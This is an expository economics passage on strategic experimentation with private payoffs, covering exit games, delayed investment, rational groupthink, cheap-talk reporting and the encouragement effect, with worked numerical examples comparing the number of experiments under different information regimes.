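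In the earlier numerical case, the running cost and the gain from a good arm are both 1, a good arm succeeds once per unit of time on average, and a lone player's cut-off is 0.25. Suppose the market is equally likely to be strong, with good arms for two thirds of the players, or weak, with good arms for one third. Each player then starts with a belief of 0.5 that their own arm is good. A lone player who has had no success gives up at time 1.10, but would stop at 1.79 if they knew the market was strong and at 0.41 if they knew it was weak.

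### How one exit leads to others

Nobody leaves before time 1.10, because even a lone player would stay until then. As with two players, those without a success can't all plan to leave at that moment, because any one of them would do better to wait an instant and count the exits. By time 1.10, 56% of players in a strong market have had no success, compared with 78% in a weak one, so the player who waited could tell from the count whether the market was strong.

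Murto and Välimäki prove that the game has only one symmetric equilibrium, in which players without a success leave at random. Each leaves with a probability that makes the information from others' exits just worth the cost of staying a moment longer. While nobody exits, that good news exactly offsets the bad news of a player's own lack of success, so the belief stays at 0.25.

An exit upsets this balance. It is 1.4 times as likely in a weak market as in a strong one (78% against 56%). An exit at time 1.10 therefore lowers the remaining players' belief that the market is strong from 0.42 to 0.34, and each one's belief that their own arm is good from 0.25 to 0.23. Each of them would leave immediately if playing alone. In equilibrium they can't all leave at once, for the same reason as before, so they randomize again, with a much higher chance that somebody leaves.

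If nobody follows the first exit, the remaining players take this as good news. With Murto and Välimäki's formulas for large groups, the chance that nobody follows is 43% in a strong market and 31% in a weak one. The ratio is again 1.4, so the absence of further exits exactly offsets the first exit, the belief returns to 0.25 and a new quiet spell begins. If several players follow, the belief falls further and even more exits are likely in the next round.

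The formulas imply a chain reaction. At time 1.10, if the market is strong, each exit sets off 0.84 further exits on average, and the chain always dies out, after about six exits on average. If the market is weak, each exit sets off 1.18 others on average, and with probability 2/7 the chain never dies out and everyone without a success leaves, which Murto and Välimäki call a collapse. When players can react almost instantly, the whole chain takes almost no time.

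In a large group, the number of exits in a wave that dies out does not depend on the group's size, so a million players reveal no more than a thousand do. This is because if many players were likely to leave at the same moment, their exits would reveal the state of the market, and each of them would rather stay to see the result.

### Why they stop too late

In a strong market, only a limited number of players leave early. Almost all the others without a success stay until 1.79, as they would if they knew the market was strong. In a weak market they should leave at 0.41, but they stay until at least 1.10 and then leave only when a wave of exits turns into a collapse. In the example this happens at 1.36 on average. Until then, each moment without a collapse makes an outside observer more confident that the market is strong, even though it is weak.

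With public payoffs, a large group would learn almost immediately whether the market is strong or weak, because successes would be twice as common in a strong market. Players without a success would then leave at the right time in either case. The payoffs below are scaled so that a player who knows from the start that their arm is good gets 1.

| | Leaves without a success, strong market | Leaves without a success, weak market | Payoff, strong market | Payoff, weak market | Average payoff |
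|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.397 | −0.013 | 0.192 |
| Large group that sees only exits | 1.79 | 1.36 on average | 0.424 | −0.039 | 0.192 |
| Large group that sees payoffs | 1.79 | 0.41 | 0.424 | 0.030 | 0.227 |

As in the symmetric equilibrium with two players, the average payoff is no higher than a lone player's. But the presence of others helps players with good arms, because they are less likely to give up too soon, and hurts players with bad arms, because they stay too long.

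The delay is longest when all the arms have the same quality. If the arms are bad, a collapse must then arrive at a rate of 1 from time 1.10 on to offset a player's own failures, so the group stops at 2.10 on average. Two players with the same numbers stopped at 1.50 on average. A large group that saw all payoffs would know almost from the start that the arms were bad.

When payoffs are public, making exit final removes the incentive to free-ride, as it did with two players. Hörner and Skrzypacz point out that final exit also makes the efficient outcome an equilibrium in the standard models. When payoffs are private, players still have an incentive to wait for others to exit.

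### How far the result depends on the model

*Learning in a Model of Exit* (Murto and Välimäki, 2006), an earlier version in which all firms face the same market, also covers other equilibria. In all of them, almost every firm in a large group eventually makes the right choice, staying in a good market and leaving a bad one. The symmetric equilibrium gives the lowest payoffs of any Nash equilibrium. Total payoffs are highest in an equilibrium in which firms do not randomize, but they are still well below what firms could earn by sharing information.

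The result that players gain nothing on average from being in a group depends on all players without a success being alike. Murto and Välimäki also consider the case where players have different running costs and the case where a bad arm can produce successes too. In both cases, some players are closer to giving up than others. Those with lower costs or better records can learn from watching them leave, so they do better than they would alone. Exits are still bunched. If all arms have the same quality, almost everyone in a large group leaves at the same moment, although players with different costs would leave at different times if they were alone.

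Slow private learning matters more. In the 2007 model of Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, a single bad payoff can make a player so pessimistic that they leave regardless of what the others do. With many such players, the exits after the first period would reveal the arm's quality, and the rest would not have to wait. In the exit game, no player becomes that pessimistic so quickly.

### When private information arrives only once

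Murto and Välimäki (2013), in *Delay and information aggregation in stopping games with private information*, study a group whose members all have the same unknown best time to invest, such as the date a market becomes profitable. Each member gets one private signal about this time at the start, and afterwards sees only when others invest. Investing is irreversible, as leaving was in the exit game.

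Players whose signals point to the earliest date invest first, and the rest follow in the order of their signals. Each acts as if everyone still waiting had a signal at least as late as their own. The longer nobody invests, the later the date they all expect. When somebody invests, the others' estimates jump to an earlier date and some may invest at once, so investments also come in waves.

In a large group, almost everyone invests at the same random moment, which is never earlier than the best date and can be much later. The players' estimates are unbiased, but players can wait if they learn that the best date is still to come and can't go back if they learn that it has passed. Only the few players with the most extreme signals reveal anything before the rest invest, so it makes no difference how well informed the rest are.

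In one of Murto and Välimäki's examples, the best date to invest is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a player loses the square of the distance between that date and the one they choose. Suppose each player gets a signal of the best date that is right with probability 0.8. A lone player invests at 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the signal, and loses 0.16 on average. Players in a large group would lose almost nothing if they shared their signals, but they lose 0.10 on average if they see only one another's investments. When the best date is 1, almost all of them wait until 1 and lose nothing. When it is 0, they wait at least until 0.2, and half the time beyond 0.33, so they lose 0.20 on average, more than the 0.16 they would lose alone.

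In the investment game, players gain on average from watching others, unlike in the exit game. Murto and Välimäki attribute the lack of gain in the exit game to its special payoffs. In the investment game, players have different signals from the start, and those whose signals suggest investing late can wait while others reveal theirs.

The best time to invest might also be either immediately or never, as in an earlier model by Chamley and Gale. All investment then happens at the start, and it may stop for good even if the project is worthwhile. When players learn privately over time, as in the exit game, their beliefs can't get stuck this way.

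### Slow learning when nobody has a reason to wait

In these games, players learn less than they would from public payoffs because an action reveals only part of what a player knows, and because players delay acting to see what others do. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) studies a model without this delay. Each member of a group gets a new private signal in every period whatever they do, chooses an action, and then sees what everyone else chose. Members care only about the current period, so they have no reason to experiment or wait.

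One of their examples is a group of shopkeepers in separate markets who sell the same new product. Each sees how many people come in to ask about it, a number that does not depend on the price, and also sees the prices the others charge.

Harel and colleagues measure the speed of learning by the rate at which a person's probability of choosing the wrong action shrinks, which is roughly constant over time. If n people share their signals, they learn n times as fast as one person alone. If they see one another's actions but not their signals, their speed cannot exceed a fixed limit, however large the group. With normally distributed signals, the limit is four times a lone person's speed, so four people who share their signals will eventually make fewer mistakes than a thousand who see only one another's actions.

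Learning is slow because a wrong consensus, though it eventually breaks, can last a long time. If everyone happens to choose the wrong action early on, each person needs strong evidence of their own to switch, and every period in which nobody switches makes the others slightly more confident in that action. Harel and colleagues show that if such a consensus lasts long enough, each member's own signals almost certainly point to the right action, yet they all still choose the wrong one.

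Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, find a similar limit when people care about the future and see only their neighbours in a network, provided that information can travel between any two members. If others' actions became much more reliable than a person's own signals, people would ignore their own signals, and their actions would reveal nothing new. When each signal is right 90% of the time, a group of 1,000 learns no faster than ten people who share their signals, so at least 99% of the private information is lost.

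*The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) proves that whatever strategies people follow, even if a planner chooses them, at least one member of the group learns no faster than a fixed limit. People can reveal their signals only by often choosing a worse action. A planner could have some members do this so that the others learned faster, but in equilibrium nobody accepts that role, because anyone can do as well in the long run by copying a neighbour.

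These limits concern the long run and don't explain the delay in the exit game. Harel and colleagues note that if the strength of each signal is fixed, then as the group grows, its members almost certainly choose correctly from the second period on, because the first round of actions reflects so many independent signals. The small remaining risk of error still declines slowly. Early losses appear only if individual signals get weaker as the group grows, so that the group's total information stays the same. In one such case, the members of a very large group choose correctly with a probability of at most 0.84 in each early period, but if they shared their signals, they would reach 0.98 by the fourth period.

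In the exit game, there is no such first round, because players would rather see others leave before deciding. A planner who saw only exits could create one. In a group of a million players, the planner could order 10,000 to leave at time 0.1 unless they had had a success. About 94% of them would leave in a strong market and 97% in a weak one, and with 10,000 players the difference would be unmistakable. The other 990,000 could then leave at the right time, 0.41 or 1.79. Exits alone can therefore provide the information, and the delay until 1.36 comes from each player's incentive to stay and watch the others leave.

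## Private payoffs when players can talk

Players in the exit games could not ask one another how things were going, but people often can. In the 2012 working paper, Heidhues and colleagues describe two restaurant customers with the same tastes and a new dish on the menu. Each can try the dish, watch whether the other orders it, or ask how it was. Their model, published in final form in 2015, adds communication to a game with private payoffs.

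At the start of each period, each player sends the other a message. The messages are cheap talk, meaning that they have no direct effect on payoffs and the recipient cannot verify them. Both players then choose an arm at the same time, and each sees the other's choice but not the resulting payoff. As before, a single success proves the arm good.

Unlike in the exit games, players can stop and start again at any time, so they can free-ride. If stopping were final, honest reports alone would make the efficient outcome an equilibrium, just as visible payoffs would.

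### Why a report of success is credible

Suppose the players agree to report a first success immediately and to ignore all other messages. A player who has had a success knows that the arm is good and will use it from then on, whatever the other player believes. That player gains nothing by hiding the success, and so is willing to report it.

A player without a success gains nothing by claiming one. The other player would believe the claim and use the risky arm in every later period, regardless of results, so that player's choices and messages would no longer reveal anything. The liar would then have to rely on their own experiments, like a lone player. An honest player can do at least as well, because they can always ignore what they hear.

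Reports can therefore replace visible payoffs. Heidhues and colleagues prove that for every equilibrium with public payoffs, there is an equilibrium with private payoffs and talk in which the same experiments and results occur with the same probabilities. The proof also covers equilibria in which players use their messages as a lottery to decide whose turn it is. In the working paper, a message is a number between 0 and 1, so players can use the digits in odd positions for the lottery and those in even positions for the report.

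Private payoffs therefore need not hurt players who can talk. But immediate reports also bring back the free-riding that comes with public payoffs, and the two players again make about as many experiments in total as one would alone.

### Saying nothing until the end

The players can do better by delaying their reports. In Example B, a good arm succeeds with probability λ = 0.1 per use, the discount factor is 0.95, and the prior belief is 0.5. The cost c and the expected gain g are both 1, as in Example A. A lone player stops when the belief falls below 0.256, after 11 failures. A planner who has both players experiment at once stops when it falls below 0.178, after eight periods and 16 failed experiments. With public payoffs, no equilibrium has more than 12 experiments.

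Now suppose both players use the risky arm for eight periods without exchanging any meaningful messages. At the start of period 9, each reports whether they have had a success. If either has, both use the risky arm forever. Otherwise, both stop using it.

This silence costs nothing. Both players are going to use the risky arm for eight periods anyway, so an earlier report would not change what anybody does. But it does change what they believe. A player who hears nothing loses confidence only through their own failures, which are half of the total:

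| Start of | Belief, counting own failures | Belief, counting both players' failures |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Period 4 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Period 6 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Period 8 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Period 9 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

With public payoffs, the common belief would be below the lone player's cut-off by period 7, and experimentation would end. In the silent phase, neither player's belief gets that low. The players also expect to gain from the report in period 9, which will give each of them the results of the other's eight experiments. If both follow the plan, each has an expected payoff of 0.270 per period, compared with 0.195 for a lone player.

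### How a pause is punished

Silence alone does not keep the players experimenting. Suppose player 1 has failed seven times and considers using the safe arm in period 8. If the risky arm is good, there is a 57% chance that player 2 will have had a success by the end of that period. One more experiment is therefore worth less to player 1 than to a lone player with the same belief. If player 2 still reported honestly in period 9, player 1 would get 0.175 by using the safe arm in period 8 and 0.171 by experimenting.

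Heidhues and colleagues deter the pause through player 2's beliefs. If player 2 sees player 1 use the safe arm during the silent phase, player 2 concludes that player 1 has already had a success. Player 2 then uses the risky arm forever and sends no more meaningful messages. Player 1, who has had no success, can learn nothing more from player 2 and has to continue alone. In Example B, player 1's payoff from pausing therefore falls to 0.024.

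Player 2 carries out this punishment willingly, since anyone convinced that the arm is good wants to use it. But if the arm is bad, player 2 loses 1 in every period and never finds out. A good arm can also fail, so under Bayes' rule no number of failures can lower a belief of 1.

Sequential equilibrium permits this interpretation of a pause because its consistency condition does not specify which players are more likely to make mistakes. Suppose a player who has had a success uses the safe arm by mistake one time in a thousand, and a player who has not had one does so one time in a million. After seven failures of their own, player 2 would then believe there is more than a 99% chance that a pausing player 1 has had a success.

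### What the result needs

A pause in period 1 needs a different punishment. Nobody has experimented yet, so player 2 cannot take the pause as a sign of success. Instead, player 2 reports the result of their own first experiment. If it failed, the players then behave as in a symmetric Markov equilibrium with public payoffs and report honestly. This punishment is milder, but it still deters a pause in Example B, where a player who pauses in period 1 gets at most 0.252, compared with 0.270 from following the plan.

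The theorem requires a sufficiently optimistic prior because of this first period. At or above the myopic cut-off, experimenting brings no expected loss, so there is none to avoid by resting. Heidhues and colleagues show that somewhat lower priors work too. In Example B, a prior of about 0.24 is enough, slightly below the belief at which a lone player would be willing to start. They also note that the condition could be relaxed if each player saw one free draw from the risky arm before the game. The other player could then also interpret a pause in period 1 as a sign of success, and the theorem would hold for every prior at which the planner wants both players to experiment.

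The plan is also an equilibrium for any prior above the cooperative cut-off if periods are short enough. A player who rests for one very short period saves almost nothing, and play then moves from cooperation to a symmetric Markov equilibrium, in which both players do worse. The plan is slightly inefficient because it always has either both players experiment or neither. A planner who could treat them differently would sometimes have one player make a last experiment alone, but in one period at most, and the gain from this goes to zero as periods shrink.

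The first-period punishment is harder to establish for larger groups. With two players, Heidhues and colleagues prove that the symmetric Markov equilibrium is worse than everyone experimenting down to the lone player's cut-off, and so worse than the plan. The proof fails for three or more players, because one piece of bad news can then cancel a whole round of experiments, including some that were worth making. The problem disappears if the probability of success per period is low enough, which short periods guarantee.

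In the 2012 working paper, messages could be any number between 0 and 1. By 2015, Heidhues and colleagues had shown that two possible messages per player are enough. The published theorem always assumes that the success probability is not too high, while the working paper needed this condition only for groups of more than two. The working paper uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, with an added rule that players may not change their beliefs in response to an event that cannot contain news. A discussion paper of May 2015 still uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but the journal article establishes the result for sequential equilibrium.

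None of these versions predicts that players will cooperate, since the equilibria with immediate reports and free-riding remain.

### Would a player who has succeeded ever stop?

The weak point of the construction is how player 2 interprets a pause. A player who has had a success would lose by stopping, yet when player 1 pauses, player 2 becomes certain that player 1 has had a success. Heidhues and colleagues acknowledge in the working paper that this may seem unusual. They imagine player 2 thinking that player 1 would not have been so careless without already knowing that the arm is good.

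Renault and colleagues reject this reasoning because it attributes an unexpected move to a choice that could never be in that player's interest. They restrict attention to equilibria without such beliefs, and the next section uses their restriction. A pause more naturally suggests that the player has had only failures and is losing hope.

Heidhues and colleagues also construct a second equilibrium, with pessimistic beliefs, meaning that a player who is still uncertain and sees the other unexpectedly use the safe arm concludes that all of the other's experiments so far have failed. The players again experiment without talking and report at the end. If one of them unexpectedly uses the safe arm, however, they report honestly in the next period and then behave as in a symmetric Markov equilibrium with public payoffs.

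This is a weak threat, as Example B shows. If player 1 rests in period 8, player 2 reports in period 9 as they would have anyway. If both have failed throughout, the belief is then 0.17, and neither would have experimented further in any case. Player 1 gets the 0.175 calculated above, which is more than the 0.171 from working, so the eight silent periods are not an equilibrium with pessimistic beliefs.

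The construction therefore has to make resting unattractive in itself, so it starts from a prior high enough that a player who sees only their own failures stays above the myopic cut-off for the whole silent phase. The risky arm then has a higher expected payoff than the safe arm in every silent period, even without counting the value of the information it provides. Resting lowers both the player's current expected payoff and their future payoff.

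For two players in Example B, this requires a prior of about 0.83. At that prior, the planner wants both players to experiment for 15 periods. In the last period, a player who has had only failures still believes the arm is good with probability 0.53, while someone who had seen all 28 failures would put the probability at 0.20. The pair makes 30 experiments if none succeeds, while a lone player would make 26. For priors slightly below 0.83, a shorter silent phase still produces more experiments than any equilibrium with public payoffs.

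Shorter periods do not lower this requirement. Each failure becomes less informative, but the silent phase contains more periods, so a player's own failures lower their belief just as far. In the continuous-time case discussed earlier, where the discount rate is half the success rate, the required prior also approaches about 0.83. Adding players does lower the requirement, because a larger group gathers enough evidence sooner. This shortens the silent phase, while each member's confidence falls no faster. With five players in Example B, a prior of about 0.65 is enough.

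### When a report turns out to be false

Pessimistic beliefs only partly resolve the objection, because they apply only to players who are still uncertain. In both constructions, a player who has heard a report of success stays convinced that the arm is good, even if the player who reported it then uses the safe arm. Renault and colleagues point out that the equilibria in the published article also have this feature.

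Players report honestly only because they keep believing a reported success, even when the other player's later actions contradict it. Suppose that both players in Example B have failed for eight periods, and that player 1 falsely claims in period 9 to have had a success. The players report simultaneously, so player 1 still hears player 2's honest report. Player 2 then uses the risky arm, while player 1 uses the safe one. If player 2 realized in period 10 that somebody with a success would not have stopped, player 2 would stop too, unless the experiment in period 9 had succeeded. Player 1 would then learn the result of an extra experiment without running it. This would be worth about 0.014 to player 1, compared with nothing after an honest report, so the lie would be profitable.

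The difficulty disappears if players can prove their successes, as a laboratory can by publishing its data, because nobody can then make a false claim. Heidhues and colleagues note that both constructions also work with hard evidence. A player who has succeeded is unaffected by what the other does, and so is willing to withhold the proof until the agreed time.

They also consider a risky arm that can produce conclusive bad news, such as a proof that a research project is impossible. Players report bad news immediately, since someone who knows the arm is bad will never use it again and has no reason to mislead the other player. They keep successes to themselves until the end, as before. After the first period, the other player can take an unexpected pause as a sign of bad news and stop experimenting. This deters pauses without assuming that the pausing player acted against their own interest.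 Players must still start out confident enough to stay above the myopic cut-off during the silent phase. The argument also assumes that good arms produce successes more often than bad arms produce conclusive bad news, so that a period without either makes players more pessimistic.

### What the talking contributes

If everyone follows the plan, the players exchange meaningful messages only once, and they could skip even that exchange. In period 9 of Example B, each player could use the risky arm if they had had a success and the safe arm if not. By period 10, both would know everything they would have learned from the messages.

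Heidhues and colleagues argue that talk matters mainly after a player departs from the plan. Truthful reports guarantee that the players can then fall back on a simple equilibrium in which they behave as if payoffs were public. Without messages, each player would have to infer what the other's later choices reveal, knowing that the other might be experimenting only to suggest a success. The working paper leaves open what equilibria the game without messages has.

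## Private payoffs without talk, when players can switch back and forth

When players can't send messages but can return to the risky arm after leaving it, they learn about each other's payoffs only from each other's actions. In 2016, Hörner and Skrzypacz called this case largely unsolved. They knew of no model in which strategic interaction makes players experiment too much, and wondered whether differences between players might produce one. Exit games come close, since players often stay past the planner's stopping point, but they can't return once they leave.

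Brânzei and Peres (2019), in *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation*, study two players who see which arm the other uses but not the other's payoffs. The risky arm's success rate can follow almost any probability distribution, instead of being simply good or bad. If a lone player would try the risky arm, at least one of the two tries it in every Nash equilibrium, and both eventually settle on the same arm for good. Aoyagi had proved a similar result for players who choose between two risky arms. Brânzei and Peres also find a range of payoffs for the safe arm in which each player does strictly better than alone, whereas players did no better than alone in the symmetric equilibria of the exit games.

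These results don't show how much the players experiment. Renault and colleagues work this out for the model introduced at the start, in which two players alternate and a single success proves the arm good.

### Continuing as a sign of success

A player who has had a success uses the risky arm from then on. When player 1 keeps using it, player 2 cannot tell from this alone whether player 1 has succeeded or is still trying. A player who has failed can exploit this by continuing, so that the other suspects a success and experiments too.

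Suppose the prior in Example A were 0.36 instead of 0.34. With public payoffs, the players would run one experiment. With private payoffs, they might try to do the same. Player 1 would experiment in period 1 while player 2 watched. If the experiment failed, player 1 would return to the safe arm in period 2. If player 1 used the risky arm again in period 2, player 2 would take this as proof of a success and join in.

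After a failure, player 1's belief is 0.22, which is below the lone player's cut-off of 0.25. Another try is not worthwhile for its own sake, but it would also make player 2 try the arm once. Player 1 would bear an expected loss of 0.112, but would gain 0.088 from the chance that their own try succeeds and 0.035 from the chance that only player 2's does. The total gain of 0.123 exceeds the loss, so player 1 would rather pretend to have succeeded, and the players cannot stop after one experiment.

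Renault and colleagues call this an encouragement effect. In Bolton and Harris's model, a player encourages others through the results of an experiment, which everyone sees, whereas here a player encourages them through the choice of arm, whatever the result. But player 2 knows that player 1 is tempted to do this and takes it into account when interpreting player 1's choices.

### More than with public payoffs, but not forever

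Let N* be the number of failures after which a lone player with the same prior would stop. If the arm is bad, two players with public payoffs make exactly N* experiments between them. Renault and colleagues prove that with private payoffs they make at least N* in total and always stop eventually. The theorem covers every Nash equilibrium, with or without randomization, except when the prior is such that some number of failures would bring the belief exactly to the lone player's cut-off.

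Private payoffs can't reduce the number of experiments because they can't make an unsuccessful player more pessimistic than public failures would. At worst, the player assumes that all the other's experiments have failed too, and holds the belief both would hold if payoffs were public. Usually the other may have succeeded, so the belief is higher. As long as the players have made fewer than N* experiments, every player's belief is therefore above the lone player's cut-off. As with public payoffs, somebody would then rather experiment alone than let experimentation end.

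It is less obvious that the players stop playing a bad arm. Each might take the other's persistence as a sign of success and blame their own failures on bad luck, so they could keep each other playing it. Renault and colleagues rule this out in two steps.

Suppose first that the players have failed so often that anyone who knew of all the failures would be below the floor mentioned earlier, at which an experiment is not worthwhile even if the player would learn the full truth right after it. If one player now uses the safe arm, the other learns that this player has had no success. If the second player has had none either, that player now knows of every failure and uses the safe arm too, which reveals the second player's own failures to the first. Neither goes back, so the players can't alternate between the arms forever.

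The remaining possibility is that both players use the risky arm forever although it is bad. The argument showing that two players in the exit games always abandon a bad arm rules this out too. Once one player's persistence no longer depends on their results, the other learns nothing from seeing them continue, so the other's own failures eventually make them stop.

### Reasonable beliefs

With private payoffs, there can be Nash equilibria in which each player uses the risky arm for a fixed number of periods and then stops unless they have succeeded, which reveals their results. If one player pauses early, the other uses the risky arm forever and so reveals nothing. Because players want to see each other's results, this threat can keep them experimenting well past the point where a lone player would stop. In the 2025 version, Renault and colleagues show that the number of experiments in such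 equilibria can be arbitrarily many times the lone player's number and about 2.3 times the planner's.

The threat resembles the punishment that Heidhues and colleagues use to sustain their silent phase, and the same objection applies, because the other player has to interpret a pause as a sign of success.

Renault and colleagues therefore add two conditions, and call beliefs that satisfy them reasonable:

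- If a player uses the safe arm, the other concludes that all of that player's experiments so far have failed.
- If the player then goes back to the risky arm at their next turn, the other draws no conclusion from that choice.

If player 1 uses the risky arm, then the safe arm, then the risky arm again, player 2 thus believes that the first experiment failed and knows nothing about the latest one. Player 2 can't read a pause as a sign of success. A player who has become certain that the arm is good also can't stay certain once the other abandons it, whereas players do stay certain after a false report in the equilibria of Heidhues and colleagues. Someone who pretends to have succeeded can therefore fool the other only while they keep using the risky arm and forgoing the safe payoff.

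For any given strategies, exactly one set of beliefs meets these conditions. The conditions are fairly mild, since most of the standard refinements of sequential equilibrium already imply the idea behind them. The game always has a sequential equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, but sometimes no such equilibrium meets the conditions. An equilibrium that does meet them always exists, though it may require randomization. In the rest of this section, a reasonable equilibrium is a sequential equilibrium with reasonable beliefs, and a pure equilibrium is one in which nobody randomizes.

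### The encouragement cut-off

The temptation to pretend leads to a new cut-off. Suppose player 2 has just used the safe arm, and player 1, who has had no success, expects player 2 to respond to his next choice as follows. If player 1 uses the risky arm, player 2 will take this as a sign of success and use the risky arm once. If player 1 uses the safe arm, player 2 will use it too. Player 1 also expects both to stop experimenting after that unless one of them has succeeded.

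If player 1's belief is p, using the risky arm brings the same expected loss and the same chance of a success as a lone player's last try. It also brings a possible gain from player 2's experiment, because with probability p(1 − λ)λ player 1 fails but player 2 succeeds. Player 1 finds out only when player 2 uses the risky arm again in the next period, so the gain begins a period later and is worth δ²g.

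The encouragement cut-off p̂ is the belief that solves the lone player's equation with this gain added:

(1 − δ)(p̂λm − c) + δp̂λg + δ²p̂(1 − λ)λg = 0

and solving for p̂ gives

p̂ = c(1 − δ) / [c(1 − δ) + g(1 − δ + λδ(1 + δ − λδ))].

In Example A, p̂ is 0.2/0.96, or about 0.208. At that belief, the expected loss is 0.117, the chance of player 1's own success is worth 0.083, and the chance of player 2's success is worth 0.033.

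The encouragement cut-off p̂ always lies between the planner's cut-off p** and the lone player's cut-off p*. In Example A, p** is 0.160, p̂ is 0.208 and p* is 0.25. The encouragement cut-off is below p* because player 1 benefits from two experiments while running only one.

To see why p̂ is above p**, suppose that both players experiment once and then immediately learn both results. Player 1 is better off than in the situation that defines p̂, because there is no wait for player 2's result, and so breaks even at a lower belief (0.2 in Example A). Player 2 also breaks even at that belief, so the planner does no worse than with the safe arm. The planner's cut-off p** is therefore no higher than this belief, which is below p̂.

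The cut-offs p̂ and p** are also close. Renault and colleagues prove that two failures are always enough to take a belief from p̂ to below p**. If players are very patient, the odds at p̂ are the lone player's cut-off odds divided by 2 − λ, and the planner's cut-off odds are the lone player's divided by 2. So with a success probability of 0.1, a player who can draw the other into experimenting is willing to go on almost as long as a planner would want.

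### Bounds on the number of experiments

In every reasonable equilibrium, an unsuccessful player whose belief is below p̂ uses the safe arm. Pretending for longer could draw out more experiments from the other player, but if one round of pretending is not worthwhile, several rounds are not either. After each failure, the first player is more pessimistic. The other player has also made more experiments whose results are still hidden, and the first player could learn those results at once by stopping.

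In the other direction, if the prior is above the lone player's cut-off and the arm is bad, players in a pure equilibrium keep experimenting until their belief is at most p̂. Otherwise, the last player to experiment would stop with a belief above p̂. That player could gain by using the risky arm once more, because the other would take it for a success and experiment. This happened at the prior of 0.36.

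These two results limit the total number of experiments. Let N̂ be the number of failures that takes the prior below p̂, and N** the number of experiments the planner wants. Because p̂ is so close to p**, N̂ is between N** − 2 and N**. In a pure reasonable equilibrium, the players make at least N̂ experiments, since otherwise their final belief would be too high. Each player stops after at most N̂ failures of their own, so together they make at most 2N̂. If the prior is above the lone player's cut-off and the arm is bad, the total is therefore between N** − 2 and 2N**.

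Renault and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the 2025 version that the amount is at least the social optimum. The theorem in both versions allows for a shortfall of up to two, which they regard as unimportant because N** is usually large when players are patient. The upper bound is tight because, for some parameters, the players come as close as one likes to making twice the planner's number. With more players, the factor of 2 becomes the number of players.

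The bounds apply only if some player has a reason to start experimenting. If the prior is below the lone player's cut-off, nobody experiments in any pure reasonable equilibrium, although the planner would want them to at any prior above p**. The encouragement effect can prolong experimentation but can't start it, because a player can't pretend to have succeeded before trying anything.

### Example A: the right number, but late news

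With the original prior of 0.34, one failure lowers a player's belief to 0.205, just below the encouragement cut-off of 0.208. The natural strategy is to experiment whenever one's belief is at least p̂. If both players follow it, each experiments in period 1 and stops after a failure.

In period 1, player 2 chooses whether to experiment or wait for player 1's result. Player 1 will continue in period 2 only after a success, so player 2 can learn the result without experimenting, by seeing whether player 1 continues. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.136 to player 2 and experimenting is worth 0.14, so player 2 experiments. With public payoffs, player 2 would have seen the failure before choosing and would have stopped.

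Player 1 does better by going first than by waiting for player 2 to do so. Going first is worth 0.126, while waiting would put player 1 in player 2's position one period later, which is worth 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.112. If player 1 fails, pretending in period 2 to have succeeded is worth 0.013, and stopping is worth 0.082. Stopping is better because player 2 reveals their own result either way, and does so sooner if player 1 stops.

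The players make two experiments, as the planner would want, but information travels more slowly than under the planner. Each player's own experiment has an expected loss of 0.064 and an expected gain of 0.136. With probability 0.34 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.085, only the other player succeeds. If only player 1 has succeeded, player 2 sees player 1 use the risky arm in period 2 and joins at once, which adds 0.068 to player 2's payoff. If only player 2 has succeeded, player 1 goes back to the safe arm in period 2, sees player 2 continue, and joins in period 3, which adds only 0.054 to player 1's payoff. Player 1's payoff is therefore 0.126, and player 2's is 0.14, the same as under the planner.

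Hiding the payoffs raises the total from 0.242 to 0.266 in this case and spreads the burden evenly. Player 2 would still prefer public payoffs, as long as player 1 was the one to experiment.

This outcome depends on a narrow range of priors. If player 2 is about to learn the results of n experiments by player 1, an experiment of player 2's own is useful later only if all n have failed. The belief at which it is just worthwhile is therefore higher than p*:

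p*ₙ = c(1 − δ) / [c(1 − δ) + g(1 − δ + δλ(1 − λ)ⁿ)].

In Example A, p*ₙ is 0.333 for n = 1 and 0.4 for n = 2, and it approaches the myopic cut-off of 0.5 as n grows. Renault and colleagues prove that experimenting at every belief from p̂ upwards is a reasonable equilibrium if and only if a player who has failed N̂ − 1 times still has a belief of at least p*ₙ, where n = N̂. With the costs and success rate of Example A, this holds only for priors from 0.333 to just under 0.345. The table shows some lower priors, at which either one player experiments while the other watches or neither experiments.

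| Prior | Planner | Public payoffs | Private payoffs (pure reasonable equilibrium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.26 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.32 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.34 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

At a prior of 0.32, player 2 would rather wait for player 1's result than experiment (0.128 compared with 0.12), and after a failure player 1 is too pessimistic to pretend. The players then make one experiment too few, so the allowance in the lower bound is sometimes needed.

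### Example C: twice too many

Private payoffs can also lead to too many experiments. In Example C, trying a good arm nearly always reveals that it is good. Each use costs c = 1, a success pays m = 2.5, a good arm succeeds with probability λ = 0.8, the discount factor is δ = 0.5 and the prior is 6/7, or about 0.857. The expected gain g is again 1.

One failure lowers the belief from 0.857 to 0.545, and a second lowers it to 0.194. The planner's cut-off is 0.254, the encouragement cut-off 0.347, the lone player's 0.357 and the myopic cut-off 0.5. Two failures are therefore enough to stop both a planner and players who see each other's payoffs. With public payoffs, both players use the risky arm in period 1 and abandon it if both fail. Each gets 0.769, the same as under the planner.

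With private payoffs, player 1 knows only of their own failure at the start of period 2. Player 2 used the risky arm in period 1 but would have done so in any case, so player 1 learns nothing from it. At a belief of 0.545, the risky arm has a positive expected payoff even without counting the value of the information it provides, so player 1 uses it again. Player 2, in the same position, does the same. Their beliefs fall to 0.194 only in period 3, after two failures each. Player 1 then stops, which reveals player 1's failures, and player 2 stops too.

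If the arm is bad, the players have made four experiments when two would have been enough. Four is twice the planner's number, the most the theorem allows.

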